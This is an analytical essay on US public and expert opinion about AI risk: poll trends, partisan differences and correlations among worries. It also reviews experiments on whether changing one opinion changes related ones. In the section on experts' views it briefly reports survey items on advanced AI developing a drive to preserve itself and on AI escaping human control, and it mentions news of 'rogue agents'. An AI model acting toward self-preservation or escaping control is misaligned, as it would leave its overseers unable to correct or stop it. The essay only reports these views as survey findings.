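The limit of three answers also matters. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three of the most likely causes of extinction from a list. AI was on the list, but only 16% chose it, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for an asteroid. Four months later, the Observatory found 24% without reminding respondents of AI. If prompting alone explained the difference, the list should have produced the higher figure.

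Someone who fears nuclear war, a pandemic, climate change and AI, in that order, counts as concerned about AI in a poll that asks about each danger separately, but would leave AI off a list of their top three fears. There may be many such people, since four causes of extinction worried more people than AI did in YouGov's 2023 poll. A list of three measures how AI ranks against other dangers, so AI can move up someone's list just because they worry less about nuclear war.

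The kind of sample may also affect these figures. The Observatory recruits through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, and YouGov uses a panel that anyone can join. To explain why he left such polls out of his comparison, Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. The Observatory admits that some of its participants don't take every question seriously, and it does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. It puts more weight on the change over time, which is sensible as long as the share of careless answers stays about the same.

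### What AI researchers worry about most

The form of the question affects experts' answers too. A team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* how the team labelled 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common concern (10.6%), followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of answers were about existential risk, fewer than the 5.1% about hype.

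Karanam answers the question in the title with "Our survey suggests not". The survey does show that few researchers regard extinction as their main worry, which usefully corrects the idea that the whole field is deeply worried about it. But researchers were asked what worries them most, and they could worry about extinction without ranking it first.

Surveys that ask for a probability give a different impression. In 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. When asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the researchers gave a median answer of 5%. A researcher who gave that answer could still tell the London team that malicious use was the biggest worry, because criminals are already using AI and the 5% chance of disaster lies in the future. Few people would call that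 researcher unconcerned about extinction.

The result also depends on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) are labelled separately from "existential risk", although the example under "safety" is a researcher who warns that artificial general intelligence is coming before anyone is ready for it. Counting all of these raises the share to at most 12%, which is still a small minority but more than three times the figure Karanam emphasises. The share could be lower because the percentages in the full list add up to about 137%, so some answers must have received more than one label.

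### Trends since 2021

Several pollsters have asked the same questions more than once, so their results can be compared over time without differences in wording. All figures in this table are percentages of American adults.

| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew Research Center) | | | | 64 | | 71 |
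| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | | | | | 44 | 55 (March), 53 (September) |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac University Poll) | | | | | 56 | 70 |
| Names AI as a possible cause of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | | 7 | 12 | 15 | 24 | 34 |

Pew's main series jumped between December 2022 and August 2023 and has hardly moved since. In 2021 Pew used a slightly different question, which defined AI and called it "artificial intelligence computer programs". That difference in wording can't explain the jump, because the results for 2021 and 2022 are almost the same.

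Most other measures rose between 2025 and 2026. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points in less than a year. In Gallup's polling, the share who think AI does more harm than good had fallen for two years, then rose from 31% to nearly 40%.

Pew's question may be a poor way to detect growing worry. It records which of two feelings is stronger, so someone who goes from slightly worried to very worried gives the same answer both times. Pew's later research supports this. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026), based on a survey of 5,273 adults from 12–18 October, found that more adults than before thought AI was moving too fast, and more expected it to harm the environment and schools. Young adults drove the rise in those last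 two worries. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) had already reported growing concern in this group in August, when the figure for all adults was flat.

The Observatory's series has risen most steeply, from 7% to 34%. But each survey had 300 people, so chance can easily move a result by five points in either direction. The rise from 12% to 15% could be noise, while the rise from 24% to 34% is probably real, unless Prolific's users changed in some other way.

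Answers to different pollsters' questions don't form a reliable trend. The gap between YouGov's 46% in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 doesn't establish that fear of extinction rose, because YouGov asked about AI causing "the end of the human race", which is much more definite than Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten human survival". Nobody knows how people would have answered Quinnipiac's question in 2023.

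Different worries about AI don't always seem to grow together. The share of people who named AI as a possible cause of extinction was ten points higher after the summer of 2026 than in December 2025. Between March and September 2026, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives fell from 55% to 53%. Stories about rogue agents that summer may have made people think more about extinction without changing what they expected from the AI in their phones or offices. This evidence is thin because the figures come from different samples and cover different months.

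### Fear and its causes

The Observatory suggests that faster progress in AI and media attention to rogue agents may have caused the recent rise in awareness. This is plausible, but everyone surveyed lived through the same summer, so there is no comparison group. The jump in Pew's series also has too many possible causes to isolate one. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks before Pew's December 2022 survey. By the next survey, in August 2023, millions of people had tried a chatbot, technology leaders had called for a pause, and newspapers had covered both at length.

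In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. This comparison doesn't show whether using AI makes people more worried. Using AI may make people see how powerful it is, or people who are already worried may try it to understand the threat. Age could also explain the gap, because 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. If younger people also used AI more, users would have been more worried even if using it had no effect.

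These polls also don't measure how many people are sceptics. The 25% who told Quinnipiac they were not concerned about human survival may include people who accept that the danger is real but think it is a century away or have more pressing problems.

The *Politico* poll comes closer to measuring a particular doubt. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If the same people had given both sets of answers, at least about a quarter would have distrusted the leaders but still thought these warnings sincere.

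## Which beliefs about AI go together

Americans who worry about one effect of AI tend to worry about the others too. It is much less clear whether people who doubt AI's abilities also doubt its dangers, because pollsters rarely break down answers to one AI question by answers to another.

### One worry predicts another

The most detailed figures come from a study for the website Clearer Thinking, described in Travis M.'s *Study Report*. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI, including low-quality content, romances with chatbots, autonomous weapons and superintelligence, on a five-point scale from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned". Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.48. (A correlation of 0 means that one answer doesn't help to predict another, and 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly.) At 0.48, one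 answer accounts for about 23% of the variation in another, so someone who worries about scams is likely to worry more than average about superintelligence, but there are many exceptions.

Another American survey got similar results. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reports Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of questions. For k questions with an average correlation of r between them, alpha is roughly kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Eight questions about worrying uses of AI had an alpha of 0.87, which implies an average correlation of about 0.46. Five questions about whether AI would be good or bad for jobs, healthcare, public safety, education and quality of life had an alpha of 0.92, which implies about 0.70. Many people seem to have one general opinion of AI, which they apply to areas as different as healthcare and education.

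Some beliefs about AI may go together for reasons that have little to do with AI. Some people worry more than others about everything, and some choose high numbers on any scale. In an April 2023 YouGov poll on nine possible causes of human extinction, one in ten Americans were concerned about all nine and 17% about none. If the nine worries had been unrelated, then judging by the totals for each cause, fewer than one in a thousand people would have been concerned about all nine and about three in a thousand about none. Some of the causes are closely related, such as nuclear weapons and world war, but the list also included asteroids and a global inability to have children, which have little in common.

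People who worry about AI also tend to worry about other technologies. *It's not the AI, it's us* (He, 2025) used a 2021 Pew survey of 10,260 adults to sort people into three groups by how they felt about AI and about techniques for enhancing human abilities. The order of the groups, from least to most worried, was the same for technologies as different as driverless cars and gene editing. The method divides people into groups even when worry varies smoothly from person to person, so these may not be three distinct camps. But the consistent order suggests that a general attitude to new technology explains part of what people say about AI.

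### The missing question about hype

None of these studies reports whether people who think AI is overhyped or useless fear it less. Travis M. acknowledges that the study left out the possibility of an AI bubble, a worry that became more common during the study. Someone unconcerned about superintelligence may think that it would be friendly or that nobody will ever build it.

Opinion poll totals can't show whether the same people hold two views. In a spring survey, YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adult citizens choose any number of words to describe their feelings about advances in AI, and 47% chose "concerned" while 38% chose "skeptical". Those figures are possible whether all of the people who chose "skeptical" also chose "concerned" or none did. "Skeptical" is also ambiguous, because it could mean doubting that AI works or that it will do any good.

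In the *Politico* poll from September 2026, 26% of respondents thought AI leaders' warnings were marketing, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. These percentages don't show how many people held both views, since the 63% could include all of the 26% or none of them.

Two opinions can also look connected just because most people hold each of them. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned about human survival. At least 47% must have given both answers, but that overlap isn't evidence of a link between distrust and fear, because 54% would have given both if the two were unrelated.

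Pollsters already have the data to show how some of these beliefs go together. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) breaks down each answer by party, age and how much people use AI, but not by what else they believe about it. A better survey would ask the same people how well AI works now, how fast it will improve, whether it is overhyped, and how much they worry about jobs, errors and extinction. It would then report separately how each pair of answers is related. If doubting AI's abilities makes people worry more about medical errors and less about extinction, a single score for "attitude to AI" would hide both effects.

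In *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), the 98 students who had taken a class on AI tended to expect it to overtake humans sooner than the 175 who had not. They were also more likely to agree that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. This pattern would be expected if people think the danger depends on AI being highly capable, but the students who expected fast progress may not have been the same ones who took extinction seriously.

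Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) reports that 60% of people aged 18 to 24 see AI as a risk to their quality of life, and that this age group is also more likely to name climate change as the most important health issue. It says "the correlation makes sense" because data centres use energy and water. The two concerns may be linked, but these figures describe the age group as a whole, and the young people who worry about AI may not be the same people who worry about the climate.

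### Tools and agents

The evidence about experts is better. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students how far they agreed with nine statements. People who thought catastrophic risks are overstated also tended to think that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, and that humans can always turn them off. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People with the opposite "uncontrollable agent" view tended to think that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves. The correlations Field highlights are all at least 0.25.

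These beliefs go together, which is fairly reasonable. If humans can always turn AI off, that is a good reason to think the risk of catastrophe is overstated.

A small group of safety researchers may have made these beliefs look more closely linked than they are. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers gave an average of 1.29 to the statement that people can always turn AI off, and 1.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated. Academics gave 2.93 and 3.27. There were only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme. Even if the two beliefs were unrelated within each group, the difference between safety researchers and everyone else would produce a correlation of about 0.15. This difference probably explains part of the link between the beliefs, but not all of it.

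Many experts did not fit clearly into either camp. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent because a risk can be real and still be exaggerated.

Only 27% of respondents to Field's survey thought that existing methods could produce artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Safety researchers, who were the most worried group, were more likely than academics to think so. But about 90% of the people Field emailed did not reply, and AI has improved a great deal since the survey.

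### Liberals and conservatives

Fear of AI ending humanity has recently become more political. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, going from 45% to 44%.

Other polls help to date the change. In August 2023, *Poll* (2023), from the radio station WIOD, reported a YouGov poll of registered voters that showed almost no difference between the parties. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that employed Democrats were more worried than employed Republicans about losing work to AI. At about the same time, YouGov found a smaller gap when it asked whether any technology might end the human race.

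| Date | Answer | Democrats or liberals (%) | Republicans or conservatives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 42 | 45 |
| August 2023 | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race (WIOD) | 75 | 78 |
| February–March 2026 | Worried about losing job or hours to AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 50 | 32 |
| About March 2026 | Concerned about a technology ending humanity (YouGov) | 46 | 37 |
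| September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 61 | 44 |
| 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53 | 29 |
| 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders) | about 75 | about 50 |

The questions differ, so the table can't show how fast the gap grew. It does suggest that there was no gap in 2023 but there was one by early 2026.

What happened in between is less clear. Travis M. found no significant link between ideology and overall concern in October 2025, and concluded in *What's scaring people about AI?* that concern about AI "has not been politicized. Yet." Conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16), issues on which they disagree with liberals anyway. But the study could easily have missed a small gap. If the two parties are about the same size,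 the nine-point gap in the March 2026 poll amounts to a correlation of only about 0.09, which would not have been statistically significant among 403 people. As late as July 2026, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* called AI "not a polarized issue", though it also mentioned partisan differences.

Even the 17-point gap in September amounts to a correlation of only about 0.17. Yes-or-no answers give somewhat lower correlations than five-point scales do, but 0.17 is still far below the average of 0.48 between different worries about AI. Fear of AI scams predicts fear of superintelligence better than a person's vote does.

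### Why liberals became more worried

People may have taken their views from politicians. On 14 September 2026, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. His remark can't have caused the gap, because polls had already found one in the spring. It probably had little or no effect on YouGov's figures of 61% and 44% either, since they had been published by the next day.

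Trump's earlier support for AI may have mattered more. Without it, conservatives might have become more worried along with everyone else. Liberals may have become more worried because a president they dislike was promoting the technology. Two figures for each group are not enough to test either idea.

There is some evidence that voters don't simply copy their leaders' views on AI. Trump came to support federal preemption, which would stop states from making their own AI laws, in 2025, but the Institute for Family Studies (2026) reports that three polls from that year found "overwhelming bipartisan opposition" to it. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats think their own party is better at handling AI. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports that most voters in an October poll wanted new regulations.

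Another possible explanation is that liberals came to dislike AI companies. YouGov (2026) found in March that 71% of very liberal Americans had tried AI, compared with 61% of very conservative Americans, but only 18% of the very liberal used it regularly, compared with 28% of the very conservative. This would make sense if many liberals had tried AI and disliked it or the companies behind it. But there are no comparable figures from 2023, so we can't tell whether this dislike grew when the fear did. Distrust of the companies could also reduce fear, if it leads people to dismiss warnings of extinction as marketing.

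Disputes over data centres fit the timing better. Travis M. notes that worries about their pollution and their use of water and energy became more common around October 2025, a few months before the party gap appeared in polls. Democrats are also more likely than Republicans to want the government to minimise the environmental harm from AI. But opposition to data centres is widespread. In the Annenberg survey, 49% of Americans opposed new ones in their area and 21% supported them. A data centre's water use also has nothing to do with whether AI could end humanity, so this explanation works only if anger about data centres makes people more likely to fear extinction, which none of these polls tests.

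No existing survey can isolate the effect of the "hoax" remark. The *Politico* poll took place on 13–15 September, so some people answered before the remark and some after, but early respondents may differ from late ones in other ways. The later YouGov and AP-NORC polls have no matching interviews from just before the remark. The leaders of several AI companies also called for a slowdown that month, which could have affected opinion. To isolate the effect, a pollster would have to show the remark to a random half of the sample, or at least interview the same people before and after it. The later polls do show that about half of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast.

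### Believing in the danger without making it a priority

People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about what to do. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, notes that Americans in the *Politico* poll were split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were particularly keen to stay ahead. A Republican and a Democrat could therefore think AI is equally dangerous and still support opposite policies if one is more afraid of falling behind China.

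People can also believe AI is dangerous without making it a priority. In Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves only about 2% who did both.

About 7% of the voters who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with about 5% of all other voters. Because of rounding, either figure could be off by a few points, so the poll provides almost no evidence that people who believe in the danger are more likely to make AI a priority.

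Someone whose top two issues are prices and healthcare may still care a lot about AI, so the poll's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far.

Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. Voters in the poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most common. Travis M.'s results also fit this view, since 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effect on society but only 35% about its effect on their own lives.

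Some people may also feel that they can't do anything about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was job losses, including his own. He also brought up *The Terminator*, but said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". If many people feel this way, convincing more of them that AI is dangerous might not change how they vote.

Priorities can change quickly, though. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the issue would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022.

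### Why correlations can't show spread

A truck driver may worry about both his job and superintelligence because he is an anxious person, or because one worry led to the other. A survey would record the same answers in either case, so a correlation of 0.48 can't show which explanation is more common.

Doubt about one claim could also affect people's views on another without producing a correlation. If nurses and programmers all learned that AI makes more mistakes than they had thought, the nurses might become more afraid of it and the programmers less. These changes could cancel out, leaving the average fear across both groups the same.

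Repeating a survey helps only a little. Liberals may have changed their minds about extinction, data centres and AI companies between 2023 and 2026, but separate polls in those two years can't show which change came first. Some people who called themselves liberals in 2026 may not have done so in 2023.

Travis M.'s study included one experiment, which gave 200 randomly chosen participants a one-sentence definition of each concern and the other 203 a longer description with examples. The longer descriptions did not make people more concerned, so the experiment could not test whether a change in one belief spreads to another.

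## Experiments on whether changing one opinion changes related ones

To find out whether one opinion affects another, researchers have to change the first and see what happens to the second. The main experiments of this kind are about subjects such as taxes, religion, inequality and consumer products, not AI. Changing a political opinion usually left related opinions almost the same, but changing what people thought of a product or a cartoon alien often changed their opinions of similar things too.

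Converse, who introduced the idea of dynamic constraint, had no experiments of his own to test it, but he described one by the psychologist William McGuire. McGuire gave students a long questionnaire with the parts of a few logical arguments scattered through it. When the students answered the same questions a week later, their answers contradicted each other less, although nobody had pointed out the contradictions. Converse concluded that thinking about related ideas at around the same time helps people make them consistent. But McGuire's statements followed from one another by strict logic. "AI can reason" and "AI could cause human extinction" are linked much more loosely, so a person can accept either one and deny the other without contradiction.

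### What an experiment can rule out

Coppock and Green set out a model with four parts. In an AI version, they might be:

- **Information A:** a demonstration of a chatbot solving new puzzles
- **Opinion A:** whether chatbots can reason
- **Opinion B:** whether AI could escape human control
- **The belief system:** whatever general outlook ties the two opinions together, such as a view that technology companies exaggerate

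Researchers control the information and measure both opinions, but they can't observe the belief system. The model assumes that the information is randomly assigned. It also assumes that opinion A may affect opinion B but not the reverse, and that neither affects the belief system. The last assumption is that a belief system that affects one of the opinions affects both, since otherwise it would not link them.

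If the demonstration changes opinion A but not opinion B, it must have changed A directly, because changing the belief system would have changed B too, so dynamic constraint is absent.

A change in both opinions has many possible explanations. In the *Supplementary Materials* (2020) to their article, Coppock and Green list all 32 ways the four parts could affect each other under these assumptions. Both opinions change in 17 of them, but the belief system passes on the change in only 8 of those. In the other 9, the information affects opinion B directly, or opinion A affects opinion B without involving the belief system. Only opinion A changes in 3 of the 32, and the belief system does not pass on a change in any of those.

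This reasoning works only if effects on different people don't cancel out, as they would if news of AI's mistakes made nurses more afraid of AI and programmers less afraid.

### Four newspaper articles

Coppock and Green's largest experiment used four opinion articles from national publications. One argued for funding transport through fees instead of subsidies, one for a flat tax, and one for private insurance for military veterans, while the fourth defended Wall Street. All four favoured less government, so a reader persuaded that the government wastes money on railways could conclude the same about veterans' health care.

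Participants read one article or none, then answered four questions on each of the four topics. The researchers ran the experiment on 3,001 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and 2,524 from Lucid, a supplier of survey participants. They also ran it on 2,181 people they call elites, including congressional staff, journalists and political professionals. The table gives effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.42 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 66th percentile.

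| Sample | Effect on the article's own topic | Effect on the other topics | Average correlation between opinions on different topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| Elite | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Lucid | 0.245 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

The articles changed opinions on their own topics and almost nothing else. Of 144 estimated effects on other topics, 9 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 7. A month later, the effects on the articles' own topics had faded but not disappeared, and opinions on other topics still hadn't changed. So people don't seem to have just needed time to work out the implications.

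*Errata*, a note on Coppock's website, corrects the average spillover across all three samples from the published 1.4% of the direct effect to −1.7%. The 95% confidence interval runs from −8% to 6%, so any average spillover is probably small. The evidence on the elite alone is weaker, with an interval from about −26% to 26%, so a spillover a quarter as large as the direct effect remains possible.

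As Converse would have expected, the elite's opinions were more consistent than the public's. Views of Wall Street predicted views of the flat tax somewhat better among congressional aides than among ordinary people. But there was no sign that changing one of an aide's opinions changed the other. Dynamic constraint can also exist without static constraint. If an article raised everyone's support for two policies by the same amount, the correlation between the two opinions would not change, so opinions that were uncorrelated before would remain uncorrelated.

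### Closely related opinions

Railways and Wall Street have little in common beyond an abstract principle, so perhaps change spreads only between more closely related opinions. Coppock and Green tested this by asking 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. A randomly chosen group was asked about employers "who have deeply held religious convictions", and their agreement was 0.44 points higher on a seven-point scale.

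Everyone then answered four related questions about same-sex marriage and prayer in schools. The correlations between all these opinions ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, similar to those between worries about AI in Travis M.'s study, but changing one opinion still didn't change the related ones. The researchers repeated the experiment with 2,954 people. Only one of the eight estimates from both rounds was statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one expected.

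This experiment is less convincing than it looks, because the extra words may not have changed anyone's opinion. People may already have thought that religious employers deserve an exemption that other employers don't. If so, they were answering a different question, and there was no change of opinion that could spread to related ones.

An experiment by the political scientists Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White avoids this problem. They showed people a graph of income inequality in the United States, drawn so that the increase looked either small or dramatic. People who saw the dramatic version were 26 percentage points more likely to believe that inequality had increased, and 23 points more likely when Coppock and Green repeated the experiment. Belief that the economic system is fair fell by 0.18 standard deviations in the original and 0.07 in the repeat, neither of which was statistically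 significant. Both results are in the expected direction, and combining them gives a fall of about 0.10, just short of significance. There may be a spillover, but it is small for such a large change in beliefs about inequality.

Coppock and Green concede that the people who are easiest to persuade may be the ones whose opinions are least connected. Someone whose opinions are closely connected might refuse to change the first one, and an experiment would then miss the changes in related opinions that would have followed. This objection is weaker for the inequality graph, since it changed so many people's minds.

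Other researchers have mostly also found that changing one opinion doesn't change related ones. In experiments by Kyle Peyton, increasing people's trust in government did not change their support for redistribution. This is relevant to AI because distrust of companies is one suspected reason that people doubt several claims about AI at once. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found an exception. When canvassers talked to voters on their doorsteps about transgender rights, the voters' opinions on gay rights changed too. Those topics are closely related, and a conversation may make people think harder than an article does.

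### Correction and packages

If members of the elite don't adjust their own opinions to fit together, something else must make them so consistent. Coppock and Green suggest that other people chide them for being inconsistent.

The researchers tested part of this idea on people who said they wanted a smaller government but more spending on education, or a larger government but less spending on education. In two rounds, 30% and 24% of participants gave such answers. The researchers pointed out the inconsistency to a random half of these people, then asked about five other kinds of spending, such as pensions and defence. On a scale from −1 (cut all five) to 1 (increase all five), pointing out the inconsistency moved supporters of small government towards cuts by 0.17 points in one round and 0.15 in the other. There were too few supporters of large government to tell whether it affected them.

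The participants were ordinary people, so the experiment doesn't show that criticism made politicians consistent, although politicians who break with their party hear much harsher criticism from its leaders and from commentators. Some participants may also have changed their answers just to avoid looking foolish. The idea does fit a theory described by the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, in which inconsistency bothers people only to the extent that they pay attention to it.

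Converse met a man who called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for working people, yet wanted private businesses to run housing and electric power. Converse thought the man would have answered differently if the question had mentioned what good Socialists were supposed to want. People can learn which opinions go together without learning why, and Converse expected knowledge of the pairings to spread much more easily than the reasons for them.

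People can learn very quickly from political parties which views go together. In an interview with Grossmann (2022), *How we connect our political beliefs*, the psychologist Mark Brandt described telling participants which party supported a farm subsidy policy that they knew little about. They then connected the policy with that party and with almost every other issue in the study. Brandt thinks television news has a similar effect, because a viewer who hears the same pundit discuss the war in Ukraine and then an election learns that the pundit's views on the two belong together.

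Communities could produce bundles of opinions about AI in both these ways. On a forum for critics of AI, members may scold someone who praises a chatbot, and a regular reader may notice that the people who call chatbots stupid also laugh at talk of extinction. Members could come to share a set of doubts even if no doubt had led to another. None of these experiments tests whether this happens.

### Predicting where change will spread

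Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, found that change in one opinion did spread somewhat to others, and they predicted where this would occur. They drew people's opinions as a network of points connected by lines. Chambon, Dalege and colleagues (2026) explain in *Network psychometrics in practice* that a line represents the relationship that remains between two points after accounting for everything else in the network. For example, if views on crime and immigration go together only because both go with views on policing, there is no line between crime and immigration.

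About 3,000 Americans took part in each of two experiments. The researchers used an initial survey to draw the network of opinions and recorded their predictions in advance. Later they tried to change some participants' opinions about terrorism, crime or banking. They succeeded, and other opinions changed too. Opinions closer to the target in the network usually changed more. Brandt told Grossmann that these secondary changes were "not big".

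Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt's result conflicts less with Coppock and Green's than it seems to. In Coppock and Green's public samples, opinions on the four topics were almost unrelated, so a network model would also predict almost no spread between them. But by Coppock and Green's reasoning, Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt's result doesn't prove dynamic constraint, because a message about terrorism may directly affect what people think about crime. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt found that the other opinions generally changed along with the targeted one. This could be spread, but it could also happen if some people read the message more carefully than others.

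The correlations between worries about AI are only a rough guide to how changing one opinion would affect others. Brandt followed people's opinions over several years and found that the correlations in any one survey mostly reflect lasting differences between people, rather than opinions that change together within a person. The networks in these two experiments came from a single survey but were still of some use.

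### Telling people that two issues are linked

Perhaps opinions don't spread because people fail to notice the connection. Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, turns this idea into a simple model. Inconsistency between two beliefs bothers people, and the cost is λ × (the gap between the beliefs)², where λ is how much they mind inconsistency. Searching their memory for related beliefs takes effort, which costs k. A hint about the connection multiplies that cost by some number c below 1. People bring the second belief into line only if:

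λ × (gap)² > c × k

Suppose λ is 1 and the gap is 0.4, so that the penalty for inconsistency is 0.16. If the search takes 0.3 units of effort, it isn't worthwhile, but a hint that halves the effort to 0.15 makes it just worthwhile.

Keskintürk tested this on 2,414 Americans. Some saw the dramatic inequality graph, and others saw an animation about social mobility (people's chances of moving up or down the economic ladder). Some in each group also read that experts thought the two issues might be linked. The graph and the animation each strongly changed people's beliefs about its own subject but had no significant effect on their beliefs about the other, whether or not they had read about the possible link.

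In the abstract of the preprint *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems*, Keskintürk says that the other beliefs were unaffected. That is too strong, because the reported effects with the hint were in the expected direction but very imprecise. The hint was also weak. Participants who had seen the graph read that inequality "may be linked to differences in social mobility", but not whether more inequality meant more mobility or less. Most participants thought their answers were already consistent, so they may have seen no reason to change them.

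Keskintürk at first decided not to try to publish the result. According to Keskintürk, at least a dozen other researchers have looked for dynamic constraint, usually with mixed or negative findings, and most did not publish them. If so, changing one opinion probably changes related ones less often than published studies suggest.

Another possibility is that researchers often change a belief that the second opinion doesn't depend on. *When Information Affects Attitudes* used AI language models to ask people about a deeply held opinion and the belief behind it. Arguments against that belief changed the opinion more, and for longer, than arguments against another relevant belief. So proof that chatbots can reason will probably do little to change the mind of a painter who dislikes AI because it copies artists' work.

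### Lateral attitude change

Psychologists study a broader version of the same problem under the name "lateral attitude change". *Lateral attitude change* (Glaser, Dickel and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two forms. In generalisation, a message changes people's opinions of both its subject and related things. In displacement, it changes their opinion of something related but not of the subject itself.

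Linne, Glaser and Bohner (2024) explain how this might work with the example of a used-car dealer who praises an electric car. The praise automatically makes the car seem a little better, along with things people associate with it, such as other electric cars, bicycles and buses. If customers accept this impression, the result is generalisation. If they decide the dealer is dishonest, they will reject it for that car and probably for the dealer's other cars. But the dealer's dishonesty is no reason to think less of buses, so the better impression of them may survive.

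Generalisation should therefore be strongest for the topics most similar to the message's subject. Displacement should be strongest for moderately similar topics, because people will apply their reason for rejecting the message to very similar ones and will hardly connect the message with very different ones. If this is right, someone who dismisses an AI company's warning of extinction as marketing could still become a little more worried about AI weapons.

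There is fairly good evidence that opinions generalise, at least for things people have no strong feelings about. Linne, Glaser and colleagues (2020) ran three experiments in which a total of 471 people read good and bad ratings of products. Their opinions spread to other products, and the similarity of the products affected how far. Bohner, Elleringmann and colleagues (2020) showed 201 women pictures of two cartoon aliens, one paired with pleasant scenes, such as a beach, and the other with unpleasant ones, such as an oil spill. On a scale from −100 to 100, the women rated the first alien about 15 points higher than the second. They also rated aliens resembling the first about 11 points higher than those resembling the second, so the spread was about three-quarters as large as the direct effect. Contrary to the model, closer resemblance did not make the spread stronger.

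Displacement has been much harder to find. When Linne and colleagues told people not to trust the product ratings, opinions still spread from one product to another, but less. Asking the women to ignore what they had seen alongside the aliens didn't produce displacement either.

The best evidence for displacement comes from Linne, Glaser and Bohner. They asked 124 students to grade an essay, told them a professor had given it a very good or very poor grade, and let them grade it again. The students then graded a second essay. Overall, the professor's grade influenced both. But 65 students refused to change their grade for the first essay, and they gave the second essay an average grade of 1.88 if the professor had been generous and 2.37 if the professor had been harsh (in the German system, where 1.0 is best). This looks like displacement, but the students who refused were not a random group.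 They may also have kept their first grade to avoid seeming weak, while using the professor's grade as a guide to how strictly to mark the next essay.

Lateral change may be rarer in politics. *Lateral Attitude Change* reports a lack of evidence for it in a study where 180 students read either arguments against an unconditional basic income or no arguments.

Opinions may spread more to related topics when people think harder. In *Extended Persuasion* (2025), Bustos, Paredes and colleagues asked 213 students to list good or bad points of the Mediterranean diet. Among students who listed more points, opinions of the diet were more closely linked to opinions of overweight people. But being asked for good or bad points had no significant effect on what students thought of overweight people, so this study shows only a correlation. A second experiment, on coffee and chocolate, had some participants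 remember a long number to limit how much they could think about the message. The researchers report that opinions spread more among those who were free to think.

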